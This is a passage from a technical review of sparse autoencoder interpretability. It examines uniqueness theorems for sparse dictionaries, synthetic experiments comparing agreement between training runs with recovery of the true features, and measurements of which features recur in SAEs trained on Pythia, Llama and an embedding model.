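An ordinary TopK SAE with more features than dimensions can't meet the third condition exactly when $k$ is 2 or more. Any two features may be active together, so to return every code unchanged, each encoder row would need a dot product of 1 with its own dictionary vector and 0 with every other. That would make $W_{\text{enc}}A$ the $d \times d$ identity matrix, which has rank $d$, but the rank of $W_{\text{enc}}A$ is at most the number of dimensions, which is less than $d$. The dictionary may still satisfy the spark condition, which doesn't involve the encoder. But an approximate round trip only shows that two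 codes for the same activation are close.

### How far practice is from the theorem

The required number of activations grows very fast, though later results and versions with random codes need far fewer than $k\binom{d}{k}^2$.

| Result | Activations that suffice | 16 features, 3 active | 16,384 features, 64 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer, constructed codes | $k\binom{d}{k}^2$ | 940,800 | about $10^{363}$ |
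| Garfinkle and Hillar, constructed codes | $d(k-1)\binom{d}{k} + d$ | 17,936 | about $10^{187}$ |
| Hillar and Sommer, $k+1$ random codes per set of features | $(k+1)\binom{d}{k}$ | 2,240 | about $10^{182}$ |

The middle column describes Song and colleagues' synthetic experiment, which had 16 true features in 8 dimensions and 50,000 samples. That is far fewer than the 940,800 samples in the first row, but the first row is a worst-case bound. If the active features are also chosen at random, Hillar and Sommer's result gives a unique dictionary with probability at least $1-\beta$ from $(k+1)\binom{d}{k}/\beta$ samples. For 50,000 samples this probability is about 95%, so the experiment had enough data.

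Every number in the last column is out of reach. For comparison, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on 500 million tokens. The numbers in the column are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. They come from a counting argument that allows for the worst case in how a rival dictionary switches features from one activation to the next. Garfinkle and Hillar also show that the data need not contain every combination of features. For example, if 16 features are arranged in a 4 × 4 grid and only the features of one row or one column can be active together, those eight combinations are enough, because each feature is the only one that its row and column share. The theorem still requires many activations from each combination. The mathematics therefore doesn't settle whether real training sets determine a dictionary. Song and colleagues accept that nobody can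 verify this condition from finite data, and they treat high agreement on real models as empirical evidence of approximate consistency, not as a formal guarantee.

Reconstruction error is the more serious gap. Nelson and colleagues scaled the activations of the language model Pythia-160M to length one and got mean squared errors between 0.148 and 0.179, depending on the type of SAE. The part of an activation that these SAEs miss is therefore typically about 0.4 times as long as the activation. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem allows for error, but only below some limit. If another dictionary reconstructs every activation to within $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is below that limit, its vectors differ from the true ones by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$. A limit is unavoidable because one vector halfway between two features at right angles can replace both if they never fire together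 and an error of 0.71 is acceptable.

The same theorem covers a dictionary that is too large, which matters because nobody knows how many features a model has. In the grid example, a dictionary with 20 vectors instead of 16 must still contain at least 12 of the true features, up to the error.

### When codes are stable too

A unique dictionary is of limited use if its codes are not unique. In their first theorem, Nelson and colleagues construct a dictionary with non-unique codes. For every continuous encoder that uses at most $k$ features, there is a second continuous encoder that also uses at most $k$ features and stays within the same error, but activates different features on some inputs.

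Their construction amounts to putting both pairs of vectors from the plane example, $a_1, a_2$ and $b_1, b_2$, into a single dictionary, so that the activation $(4,5)$ has a code from each pair. Four vectors in a plane violate the spark condition for $k=2$, so this doesn't contradict Hillar and Sommer. The construction proves that such dictionaries exist, but training might rarely produce one.

Their second theorem gives conditions under which both the dictionary and the codes are nearly unique. It uses a stronger relative of the spark condition, the *restricted isometry property*:

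$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert Az\rVert^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 .$$

This means that the decoder roughly preserves the length of sparse codes. For two vectors of length one, the smallest possible $\delta$ is the absolute value of their cosine, so it is 0 for $a_1$ and $a_2$ but 0.89 for $a_1$ and $b_1$. For all four vectors together, some nonzero code decodes to zero, so no $\delta$ below 1 works. The spark condition only distinguishes dependent sets from independent ones, while $\delta$ also measures how close a set is to being dependent. This matters when there is error, because nearly dependent vectors allow very different codes to produce almost the same activation.

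Nobody can check the inequality for every combination of thousands of features, so Nelson and colleagues define an approximate version that covers only combinations that occur. For two inputs drawn at random, the inequality must hold for every code that uses only features active on at least one of them. Researchers can estimate this from samples.

Suppose that two SAEs both satisfy the approximate property and reconstruct essentially every input with squared error at most $\epsilon$. Suppose also that features occur in varied combinations and that the strengths of any $k$ features active together vary freely. Then, once the features are matched for order and sign, the two SAEs' dictionaries differ by at most some $\epsilon_D$ and their codes by at most some $\epsilon_z$, and both bounds shrink to zero as $\epsilon$ does. After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues formalized the proof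 in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, found that their original assumption about free variation was too weak, and strengthened it.

The theorem describes what happens as the error goes to zero, with everything else fixed. It doesn't by itself imply that an error of 0.15 is small enough. It also requires a bound on the error for essentially every input, whereas papers usually report an average. Nelson and colleagues also say they cannot claim that the agreement extends beyond the training distribution. They used the theory to design the iSAE.

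### What follows if true features exist

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, begin with an assumption that they call a postulate. For every possible input $x$, the model's representation is exactly

$$f(x) = A\,z(x),$$

where $A$ has $M$ columns of length one and $z(x)$ has at most $K$ nonzero entries, none of them negative. They also assume that $\lVert Av\rVert \ge \gamma\lVert v\rVert$ for some fixed $\gamma > 0$ and every $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries, which is the lower half of the restricted isometry property. They call the columns of $A$ and their activations *atomic*. Nothing in the theory proves the postulate. Everything else follows from it and some further assumptions, and Peng and colleagues provide Lean verifications of their theoretical results.

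Their first theorem extends the older uniqueness results to dictionaries of other sizes. It assumes that the inputs are rich, meaning roughly that every set of $K$ atomic features occurs together, with strengths that vary freely. Under this assumption, no other dictionary describes $f$ exactly with the same $M$ and $K$, and none does so with a smaller $K$. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ features can describe $f$ exactly only if it uses at least $2K$ of them on some input. For example, if a model had 100,000 atomic features and used at most 50 at a time, a dictionary with 99,999 features would need to use at least 100 on some input.

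Peng and colleagues explain this with vocabularies. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might invent the single word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, they would need a second word, "nosidewalk". They would then have as many words as someone who uses "tree" and "sidewalk", but their descriptions would be longer. The inputs need to be rich because if trees never appeared without sidewalks, "sidewalktree" would be a good word. Richness is a strong assumption for a language model, because it excludes any two features that can never be active together.

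The second theorem, the "recovery principle", concerns dictionaries that are too small and only approximate. Let $p_i$ be the probability that atomic feature $i$ is active, and let $T(d)$ be the sum of these probabilities over all features except the $d$ most common. Consider any dictionary with $d$ vectors and at most $K$ active at a time whose loss is within a constant factor of the best possible. It contains a close match for every atomic feature with

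$$p_i \ge C\,T(d),$$

where the constant $C$ doesn't depend on $d$ or $M$. This requires further assumptions about the training data. Every input has exactly $K$ active features, no feature is always accompanied by another, and activation strengths are spread out fairly evenly.

The theorem covers any dictionary with a low enough loss, so it applies to dictionaries trained from different seeds as well as to dictionaries of different sizes. Both dictionaries must contain the most common atomic features, but they may differ on the rest. Peng and colleagues can therefore accept that many features change between runs and still hold that there is one true dictionary. In their measurements, about 70% of the features in a 4,096-feature SAE reappeared in every larger SAE.

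However, the guaranteed part may be tiny. If the probabilities fall off as $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, the theorem guarantees a number of features proportional to $d^{\,1-1/\alpha}$. For $d = 16{,}384$, this power is 128 when $\alpha = 2$ but only 1.6 when $\alpha = 1.05$, the value Song and colleagues chose to imitate common concepts in natural language. Peng and colleagues call the guarantee fairly weak and report that simulated SAEs recover far more features than the theorem guarantees.

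Their third theorem covers hierarchies, such as a "dog" feature that is active whenever "labrador" is. A large enough dictionary recovers when the parent and its children fire, but not their exact directions. If feature $j$ is active only when feature $i$ is, then for any $\lambda \ge 0$

$$z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + \lambda z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j - \lambda a_i).$$

Both sides have the same features active on the same inputs. If $a_i$ and $a_j$ are at right angles and $\lambda = 2$, the child's new direction has a cosine of only 0.45 with the old one. The "labrador" feature could therefore fire on exactly the same inputs in two runs and still fall below the usual cosine threshold of 0.7. Dictionary agreement can understate as well as overstate how much two runs have in common.

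### A circle has no preferred dictionary

All these theorems assume that some sparse dictionary describes the data, at least approximately. A simple case shows what can happen when none does. Let the activations be spread evenly around a circle of radius one, and let an SAE have four features at right angles to their neighbours, of which one may be active at a time. The SAE reconstructs each point by projecting it onto the nearest feature, which is at most 45° away. At an angle $\varphi$ the squared error is $\sin^2\varphi$, so the average is

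$$\frac{2}{\pi}\int_{-\pi/4}^{\pi/4}\sin^2\varphi\,d\varphi = \frac12 - \frac1\pi \approx 0.182 .$$

The SAE leaves 18.2% of the variance unexplained. Rotating all four features by the same angle does not make the SAE any better or worse, so the data give no reason to prefer one rotation.

Two runs can end up at most 45° apart, where their dictionary vectors match at a cosine of 0.707. This is just above 0.7, so a researcher who uses that threshold to count shared features would report that all four are shared. If each run's rotation is random, the average agreement is 0.90. The next table gives the same quantities for more features, still with one active at a time.

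| Features | Variance unexplained | Lowest agreement between runs | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.2% | 0.707 | 0.900 |
| 8 | 5.0% | 0.924 | 0.974 |
| 16 | 1.3% | 0.981 | 0.994 |

High agreement therefore does not prove that the data determine a single dictionary. The ambiguity also matters less in one respect, because with 16 features each one has a close counterpart in every other run. But when two runs are as far apart as possible, their codes use unmatched features on half of all inputs, regardless of the number of features.

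If two of the four features can be active at once, two neighbouring features can reconstruct any point on the circle exactly, however the four are rotated, so the dictionary is still not unique. The spark condition fails because it requires four linearly independent vectors, which is impossible in a plane. An L1 penalty doesn't favour any rotation either, because its average over the circle is the same for all of them. All the runs do recover the same plane.

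The circle also shows how much Nelson and colleagues' second theorem depends on low error. Suppose there are just two features, at right angles, and activations can be negative, again with one active at a time. The reconstructions are the same as with the four features. The approximate isometry property holds perfectly, with $\delta = 0$, and the activations meet the assumptions about variety. Only the small error is missing, and without it any rotation of the two features fits the circle equally well.

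### Concepts with more than one dimension

Language models seem to represent some concepts in this way. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B's activations for concepts such as dates, temperatures and colours in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* The days of the week form a loop, as other researchers had found, and colours lie on a curved surface. When Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved an activation from one value to another, such as Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output probabilities also changed gradually. This suggests the model uses the shape.

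Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways for an SAE to represent such a shape, which they call a manifold. It can *capture* the manifold with a small group of features that spans the whole subspace and is active on every point. Or it can *tile* the manifold with features that each cover one region, as the four features tile the circle. Neither representation is unique, since a subspace has many bases and a curve has many tilings. They conclude that different seeds "may yield different but equally valid decompositions". They present this as a consequence of the geometry, so it is an open question how much of the observed disagreement it explains.

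In a synthetic test with 48 known manifolds, SAEs captured the shapes best when about four features were active. With fewer, the manifolds broke into separate pieces, and with more, many redundant features fired at each point. SAEs trained on Llama resembled the case with too many active features. Most had features for the decade of a calendar year, along with features for its final digit, which fired once every ten years. The number of features needed to reconstruct a manifold was well above its dimension.

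Real concepts are also less symmetrical than a circle. For example, there are only seven days of the week, and an SAE with a feature for each has an obvious best solution. If it has only four features for seven evenly spaced days, it does best by grouping six of them into neighbouring pairs and leaving one alone. There are seven equally good ways to do this. The solution can be rotated freely only if the concept varies continuously and evenly, as hue does.

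Peng and colleagues reply that curved shapes are compatible with atomic features, because correlations between the activations of a few such features can alone produce a manifold. Small sets of their SAE features did reproduce the shapes for dates and colours. If they are right, there is a correct dictionary even for curved shapes. But the fact that a few features reconstruct a curve well doesn't show that they are the correct ones, since any rotation of the features would also reconstruct a circle well.

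Bhalla and colleagues conclude that researchers should interpret groups of features. They find these groups by modelling which features fire together or exclude each other, because features that tile the same curve may point in quite different directions. The method recovered the groups for temperature, colours and political bias without labels. They still consider it a workaround because features that respond to several things blur the groups.

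### What the loss imposes on any data

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, makes no assumption about how the data arose and works out what a dictionary must look like if it minimizes the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. At an optimum, no small change to the codes can lower the loss. For two features whose activations are sometimes zero, this gives a simple condition. Let $\theta$ be the angle between their dictionary vectors and $\bar z_2$ the average activation of the second feature. Then $-\cos\theta$ must lie between the smallest and the largest value of

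$$\frac{z_2}{\bar z_2} - 1$$

on inputs where the first feature is off. If the second feature takes its full range of values on those inputs, from zero to at least twice its average, any angle is possible. But suppose the first feature is "dog" and the second is "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so the expression always equals $-1$. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, which would make the two features identical.

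An optimal dictionary of this kind therefore never contains a feature that fires only when another one does. It has to either split "dog" into breeds or keep a "dog" feature that stays off for labradors. Under an L1 penalty, one unit each of two features at right angles adds 2 to the loss, while a single feature halfway between them gives the same activation and adds only 1.41. If several runs all lack a general "dog" feature, their agreement reflects the L1 penalty and is not evidence that the model lacks the concept. Peng and colleagues' third theorem allows both a general feature and a more specific one, because their loss limits the number of active features and ignores their strengths.

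Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and they don't imply that the optimal dictionary is unique. They also describe ideal dictionary learning, without the limits of an SAE's encoder. Even so, when Dorrell tested an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small, all pairs among 3,700 of its features met the two-feature condition on the SAE's training dataset. Some pairs violated the condition on French text, German text and code.

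The same approach applies to larger dictionaries. As in the blue square example, the penalty is lower when a combination has its own feature than when two separate features represent it. With enough features, some optimal dictionary has one for every ray of data, meaning every direction from the SAE's bias vector in which data points lie. If the data is built from a few separate categories, features stop splitting early. If the data lies on a circle, every point is on its own ray, so splitting continues until each data point has its own feature or the remaining errors are no larger than the penalty weight $\lambda$. With a very small $\lambda$, two runs that reached this optimum on the same data would agree almost perfectly, because both dictionaries would just list the directions of the data points.

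## Synthetic experiments: does agreement between runs track the true features?

The true features of a language model are unknown, so researchers can't compare an SAE's dictionary with them. Instead, they test agreement on synthetic data. They generate a dictionary of random vectors, then make each sample by picking a few vectors, multiplying each by a random strength and adding the results. After training several SAEs on these samples with different seeds, they can measure both dictionary agreement and *ground-truth recovery*, which compares each SAE with the known features, usually with the same matching rule. If the two scores rise and fall together, agreement might serve as a proxy for recovery on real models.

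Some geometry shows when to expect this. Let $t$ be a true feature of length one, and suppose that two runs learn the vectors

$$a = r\,t + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;e, \qquad a' = r\,t + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;e'.$$

Here $r$ is the cosine between each learned vector and the truth. The vectors $e$ and $e'$ are the directions of the two runs' errors, which have length one and are at right angles to $t$. The cosine between the runs is then

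$$\langle a, a'\rangle = r^2 + (1-r^2)\,\langle e, e'\rangle .$$

If the two runs' errors are unrelated, they are roughly at right angles, and the agreement is about $r^2$, which rises with recovery. For example, a recovery $r$ of 0.8 gives an agreement of about 0.64. But if both runs make the same error, their agreement is 1 however small $r$ is. Agreement is therefore a good guide to recovery only if errors differ from run to run.

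### Dictionaries of the right and the wrong size

Song and colleagues' simplest experiment used 16 true features in 8 dimensions and SAEs that also had 16 features. TopK SAEs reached a recovery of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard ReLU SAEs. Agreement tracked recovery throughout training. For the standard SAEs, both rose to about 0.72 and then fell to about 0.63.

The score of 0.63 is close to chance. In so few dimensions, two random dictionaries of 16 vectors would score about 0.6, because the measure ignores sign and uses the best pairing. At that level, runs agree with each other about as well as with the true features even if they have learned very little. The final scores therefore confirm the link between agreement and recovery when recovery is near perfect and when it is near chance.

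Real SAEs are unlikely to have exactly the right number of features. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 features for 80 true ones, recovery was 0.95 but agreement was only 0.77. The SAE had learned several near-copies of the same true feature, and the runs differed in which copies they had. Also, recovery averages over the 80 best matches, while agreement averages over all 160 features, including those with no true feature of their own to match. So an SAE that is too large can recover nearly all the true features and still look unstable across runs.

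When sparse autoencoders learned 80 features from data with 800 true ones, recovery was 0.75 and agreement was 0.60. In a follow-up with the same sizes and 20-dimensional data, the scores were 0.74 and 0.62. In 20 dimensions, 80 random vectors score about 0.67 when matched to 800 random candidates and about 0.53 when matched to 80. Both follow-up scores are therefore less than 0.1 above chance, and recovery is higher than agreement mainly because it matches each learned feature against 800 candidates instead of 80.

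The follow-up also showed that agreement between runs can rise without better recovery of the true features. Song and colleagues sorted the 800 true features into groups and built each sample from a single group. As the number of groups increased from one to 100, agreement rose from 0.621 to 0.665, while recovery stayed at about 0.74.

Other experiments varied how often the true features appeared. Song and colleagues used 10 groups of 80 features, with the most common group appearing ten times as often as the rarest. The number of SAE features representing a group grew faster than the group's frequency, roughly as frequency to the power 1.34. By that formula, about 36 of an SAE's 80 features would go to the most common group and fewer than two to the rarest. A larger experiment used 400,000 true features and an SAE with 1,000. Features that fired often were more similar across runs than rare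 ones. This pattern was weak for SAEs with 80 or 160 features and strong for one with 10,000.

### Agreement and recovery across 16 settings

Choi and colleagues tested the link on a larger scale. Their data had 768 dimensions, with about 60 features active per sample. They created 16 settings by combining four numbers of true features, from 3,072 to 12,288, with four degrees of imbalance between common and rare features. In each setting, they trained six types of SAE and their own method, ConSDL, which finds each input's code by solving an optimization problem instead of using an encoder. Every configuration used three seeds and a million samples.

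Taking each method in each setting as one data point, they found a correlation of 0.90 between dictionary agreement and dictionary recovery. For codes, the correlation was 0.99. ConSDL recovered both the dictionary and the codes almost perfectly in all 16 settings. Standard methods did well with small dictionaries and failed as the number of true features grew, even when all features were equally common:

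| True features | ReLU: dictionary recovery | TopK: dictionary recovery | TopK: code recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 3,000 | 0.983 | 0.982 | 0.862 |
| about 6,000 | 0.970 | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| about 9,000 | 0.777 | 0.227 | 0.048 |
| about 12,000 | 0.367 | 0.181 | 0.023 |

Random dictionaries of the largest size would score about 0.14, so the TopK SAE had found almost nothing there.

The SAEs recovered the codes imperfectly even where the dictionary was nearly right. To find out why, Choi and colleagues kept the trained dictionaries fixed and optimized the code for each sample. For the smallest ReLU SAE, code recovery rose from 0.833 to 0.975, which means that much of the error had come from the encoder. For the largest TopK SAE, it stayed at 0.023 because optimizing the codes can't correct wrong features in the dictionary.

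The correlation of 0.90 is strong evidence that agreement falls sharply where recovery does. But it combines very easy and very hard settings, and even a loose relationship produces a high correlation over a range that wide. Someone choosing between SAEs for a real model has one dataset and often a much narrower range of scores. Choi and colleagues say that agreement does not by itself establish recovery, and they recommend it as a complementary measure.

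### Runs that agree on the wrong features

Wang and colleagues found that agreement can be misleading within a single setting. They used 100 true features in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time and frequencies that fell steeply from the first feature to the last. They trained ten seeds each of an ordinary TopK SAE, two Matryoshka variants and their own ordered SAE, which learns features in a fixed order of importance. The last column of this table shows the agreement expected if every feature had the average recovery and the runs' errors were unrelated.

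| SAE | Agreement between runs | Recovery of the truth | Recovery squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.572 | 0.479 | 0.23 |
| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.538 | 0.502 | 0.25 |
| Matryoshka, random groups | 0.531 | 0.480 | 0.23 |
| Ordered | 0.664 | 0.814 | 0.66 |

The ordered SAE's agreement between runs is almost exactly what unrelated errors would produce. Runs of the other three types agree with each other far more than that, and more than they agree with the true features, so they must have made some of the same errors. Uneven recovery could raise the agreement expected from unrelated errors, since a few perfectly recovered features would count for more, but it could not push agreement above recovery. Chance doesn't explain the result either, because random dictionaries of this size score only about 0.25.

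Song and colleagues suggested, based on their own experiments, that agreement is a practical lower bound on recovery. The results here contradict that, since agreement was higher than recovery for three of the four SAE types. The type with the highest agreement did have the best recovery, but the ordinary SAE ranked second on agreement even though its recovery was no better than that of either Matryoshka variant.

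The ordered SAE's advantage may also depend on the setting. Its built-in preference for ordering features suited data whose features had a clear order of frequency. Wang and colleagues also ran a second experiment modelled on Song and colleagues' design, in which ordered SAEs only matched ordinary TopK SAEs. Both scored about 0.9 when frequencies were nearly equal. The ordered SAEs also had a higher reconstruction error there.

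Runs can share an error because they share the data and the loss. Suppose that an SAE has only one feature to spare for two true features, $t_1$ and $t_2$, which are at right angles and have strength 1 whenever they are active. Suppose also that $t_2$ is active half the time that $t_1$ is, and never without it. The single direction that minimizes the squared error, with no bias term, is then

$$a = 0.85\,t_1 + 0.53\,t_2 .$$

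This optimum is unique, so every run that reaches it learns the same blend of true features. Agreement between runs is 1, but the blend's best match to any true feature is 0.85, and running more seeds would not reveal the mismatch.

The limit on active features, $k$ in a TopK SAE, can also cause the same errors across runs. Song and colleagues varied $k$ on data with eight active features per sample. Recovery was best at $k = 8$ and fell more sharply below that value than above it. An SAE with too small a $k$ has to merge true features or leave some out. Song and colleagues therefore warn that high agreement with poor reconstruction may indicate consistent but incomplete recovery.

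### Good reconstruction without the true features

Good reconstruction doesn't rule out this problem. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built data from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active per sample. They gave the SAEs the correct feature count and sparsity. They tested TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, as well as JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each feature.

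When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit for every sample leaves less room for alternative solutions.

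They then made the frequencies very uneven, so that the most common features were active in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four types now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Explained variance thus did not reflect the roughly fivefold difference in recovery. A feature that is rarely active contributes little to the average error, so learning it barely reduces the loss. Wang and colleagues proposed an error measure that gives each true feature equal weight. It tracked recovery much better than ordinary reconstruction error did, but it can be computed only when the true features are known.

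Korznikov and colleagues identified a bias that all seeds share, but they did not measure agreement between runs, so their result is not a direct example of high agreement with low recovery. If every run learns the common features and misses the rare ones, the recurring features may well be real, but a concept's absence from every run is weak evidence that the model lacks it. This is a problem for an auditor who wants to rule out a rare, dangerous feature.

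TopK's success here also conflicts with its failure in Choi and colleagues' larger settings, where features were equally common too. The two studies differ in the number of dimensions, the number of active features and the details of training, so we can't attribute the conflict to a single cause. Choi and colleagues note that this sensitivity may explain why earlier synthetic studies reported both successes and failures, and that nobody knows which setting is most like a real model.

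Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, tried to make the data more realistic. Their benchmark has 16,384 features, some much rarer than others, in 768 dimensions. Many features form hierarchies, such as "dog" and "labrador", and features also tend to occur together. The SAEs have 4,096 features, on the assumption that SAEs for language models always have fewer features than the true number.

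No SAE recovered the features perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each SAE feature as a detector for its closest true feature and computed its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of the true feature's occurrences that it detects. The best type, the Matryoshka SAE, scored about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the true labels for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974, so the activations contained enough information for a linear method to detect these features more accurately than the SAEs did.

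The Matryoshka SAE recovered the true features best despite poor reconstruction, while MP-SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor recovery. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used fewer dimensions, so that the true features overlapped more, the MP-SAEs explained even more of the variance but their recovery got worse. They could use accidental overlaps between features to fit the data. On CLIP, however, the MP-SAEs' dictionary agreement was slightly higher than iSAE's. This is a reason not to rank SAE types by dictionary agreement alone, although it doesn't prove that the MP-SAEs agreed on wrong features, since CLIP's true features are unknown.

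Stronger correlations between features had a similar effect in the benchmark, raising the explained variance and slightly lowering the F1 score. This fits earlier findings that SAEs mix correlated features into one, as in the example with $t_1$ and $t_2$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five seeds at each sparsity level, and for most SAE types the scores hardly varied between seeds. The shortfall was therefore a regular result of the method rather than an accident of one run. The similar scores don't show that the dictionaries agreed, however, since different dictionaries can have the same score.

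### Features with the right direction that never fire

A recovery score based on dictionary vectors is also incomplete, because it ignores the encoder. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) studied a small network that had to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions and kept only 22 of them. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 features on the network's activations and matched each of the 22 to its closest dictionary vector. Bal then activated one true feature at a time, removed the matched SAE feature and measured the change in the network's output. Bal calls a match *causally inert* if the SAE feature never fires when the true feature is present, since removing it then changes nothing.

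The paper's abstract overstates how common inert matches are, giving a figure of up to 77% of features that pass a standard cosine threshold of 0.90. The 77% refers to 17 of all 22 matches in a deliberately poor SAE, and only one of those 17 passed the threshold. Bal later repeated the audit with fully deterministic training. Among features above the threshold, 3 of 18 were inert in the poor SAE and 2 of 22 in a good one. Bal also checked a published SAE for GPT-2 against 83 concepts. Only seven had a match above the threshold, and one of those matches was inert, but seven is too few to estimate a rate.

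The inert matches in the good SAE had cosines above 0.999. They arose because the network had stored some features in opposite directions, such as features 1 and 8, which had a cosine of −0.9998. The SAE learned one vector for both, which fired every time feature 1 was present but never for feature 8, because activations can't be negative. Keeping the cosine's sign would fix part of the problem by rejecting the match with feature 8. But two runs that both learned only feature 1's direction would agree perfectly in their dictionaries, and probably in their codes, and both would still miss feature 8.

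The cosine also tracked the effect of removing a feature less closely when the SAE was worse. Bal measured how selectively removing an SAE feature affected its true feature, and correlated the logarithm of this measure with the cosine. Among features that fired, the correlation was 0.86 in the good SAE and 0.47 in the poor one.

### Why low agreement tells more than high agreement

Low agreement between runs limits how closely both can match the true features. If two vectors are each within an angle $\theta$ of the same true feature, they are at most $2\theta$ apart. Matched features with a cosine of 0.5 are 60° apart, so at least one must be 30° or more from any true feature that both are supposed to represent, giving it a cosine of at most 0.87 with that feature. High agreement doesn't show that the runs are accurate, because two vectors can be identical and both be far from the true feature.

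Low agreement is a reason for concern, but it doesn't prove that an SAE missed the true features. The SAE with 160 features for 80 true ones had found nearly all of them, and its surplus features lowered the score. A researcher who sees low agreement can check for near-copies within each dictionary, or check whether only the rare features disagree. High agreement makes random failure in training less likely, but the runs could still share an error. Finding it requires something that the runs do not have in common, such as different data, another type of SAE or a test of when the features fire.

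All of these experiments also assume that a true dictionary exists, which Song and colleagues' critics doubt. The researchers create the dictionary themselves and generate each sample as a sparse sum of its vectors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that this makes their benchmark a minimum test, since an SAE that fails under ideal conditions is unlikely to succeed on a language model. But an SAE that passes may still fail on a language model. They acknowledge that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to model, and that nobody knows how many features or how much correlation would be realistic. If some of a model's concepts are like the circle, two runs can agree closely even though there is no true dictionary to recover.

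## Measurements on real models: which features recur and which matter

On real models, researchers cannot measure whether an SAE has recovered the true features, but they can count how many features recur when they retrain it. They can also remove features from the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. The dispute depends on both measurements, because instability would do little harm if it affected only features the model hardly uses.

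### How many features come back

Paulo and Belrose trained their main SAEs on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Two runs shared 42% of their features under a strict rule that requires both the encoder and dictionary vectors to match. For Llama 3 8B, where the SAEs were four times as large, the figure was 30%.

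They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, for a total of nine. In a single pair of runs, 58% of features had no counterpart, and about 35% of a run's features had none in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data much better than one that keeps falling towards zero. If the trend continues beyond nine runs, some features will not recur however many SAEs one trains.

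Some of the unshared features that Paulo and Belrose found are readable, like the one for country names in Supreme Court citations. Another fired on definite articles and similar words in legal and formal writing, and its description predicted with 91% accuracy which texts activated it. The feature it was paired with in the other run, at a cosine similarity of 0.27, fired on punctuation and short connecting words. Paulo and Belrose found such examples by looking for pairs in which one feature's description was accurate and the other's was not. The examples show that a run can miss a readable feature, but not how often this happens. Most features with low similarity had descriptions of low or average accuracy.

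Song and colleagues reported a more favourable result for the same language model. They trained seven types of SAE with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. TopK SAEs reached a dictionary agreement of about 0.80. Agreement was still rising for some types when training ended after 500 million tokens. The average hides a strong dependence on how often a feature fires:

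| Activations per million tokens | Features | Mean cosine between runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 | 0.280 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.742 | 0.295 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 | 0.209 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 | 0.157 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 | 0.087 |

The spread is wide in the first two rows, so some rare features have close counterparts while others have none. The 127 rarest features barely affect the overall average, which would fall by only 0.004 if all of them had a cosine of zero.

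Matched features with similar directions tended to have similar meanings. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of matched features' descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.28, and pairs below about 0.11 averaged 1.71. Each average covers only 20 pairs, but the difference is large.

Peng and colleagues compared seeds on a text-embedding model, Google's gemini-embedding-2, which turns a whole text into one vector for tasks such as search. They retrained SAEs of three sizes with new seeds and counted one-to-one feature matches with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The share of features with a match was 91.8% with 512 features, 87.0% with 4,096, and 54.5% with 32,768. The number of matched features still grew, from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856, but the number of unmatched features grew proportionally faster.

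The share of features that persisted across sizes also fell as dictionaries grew. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAE reappeared in every larger one, but only 48.5% did for the 32,768-feature SAE. Changing the seed alone gave a similar figure, 54.5%, so at that size much of the apparent effect of dictionary size may be ordinary variation between runs. These results may not carry over to the internal activations of language models, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next.

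### How 30% and 0.80 fit together

One paper's "30% of features shared" and another's "agreement of 0.80" measure different things under different conditions, so both can be correct.

| Study | Model | Features | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | Share that pass the strict rule at 0.7 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Share that pass the strict rule at 0.7 | 42% |
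| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Mean cosine of matched pairs | about 0.80 |
| Peng and colleagues | gemini-embedding-2 | 32,768 | Share with a one-to-one match at 0.7 | 54.5% |

Pairs below the 0.7 cut-off still contribute to a mean cosine, but the strict rule counts them as unmatched, along with pairs whose encoder vectors don't match. Llama 3 8B is also about fifty times the size of Pythia-160M, and its SAEs had eight times as many features as the ones that reached 0.80.

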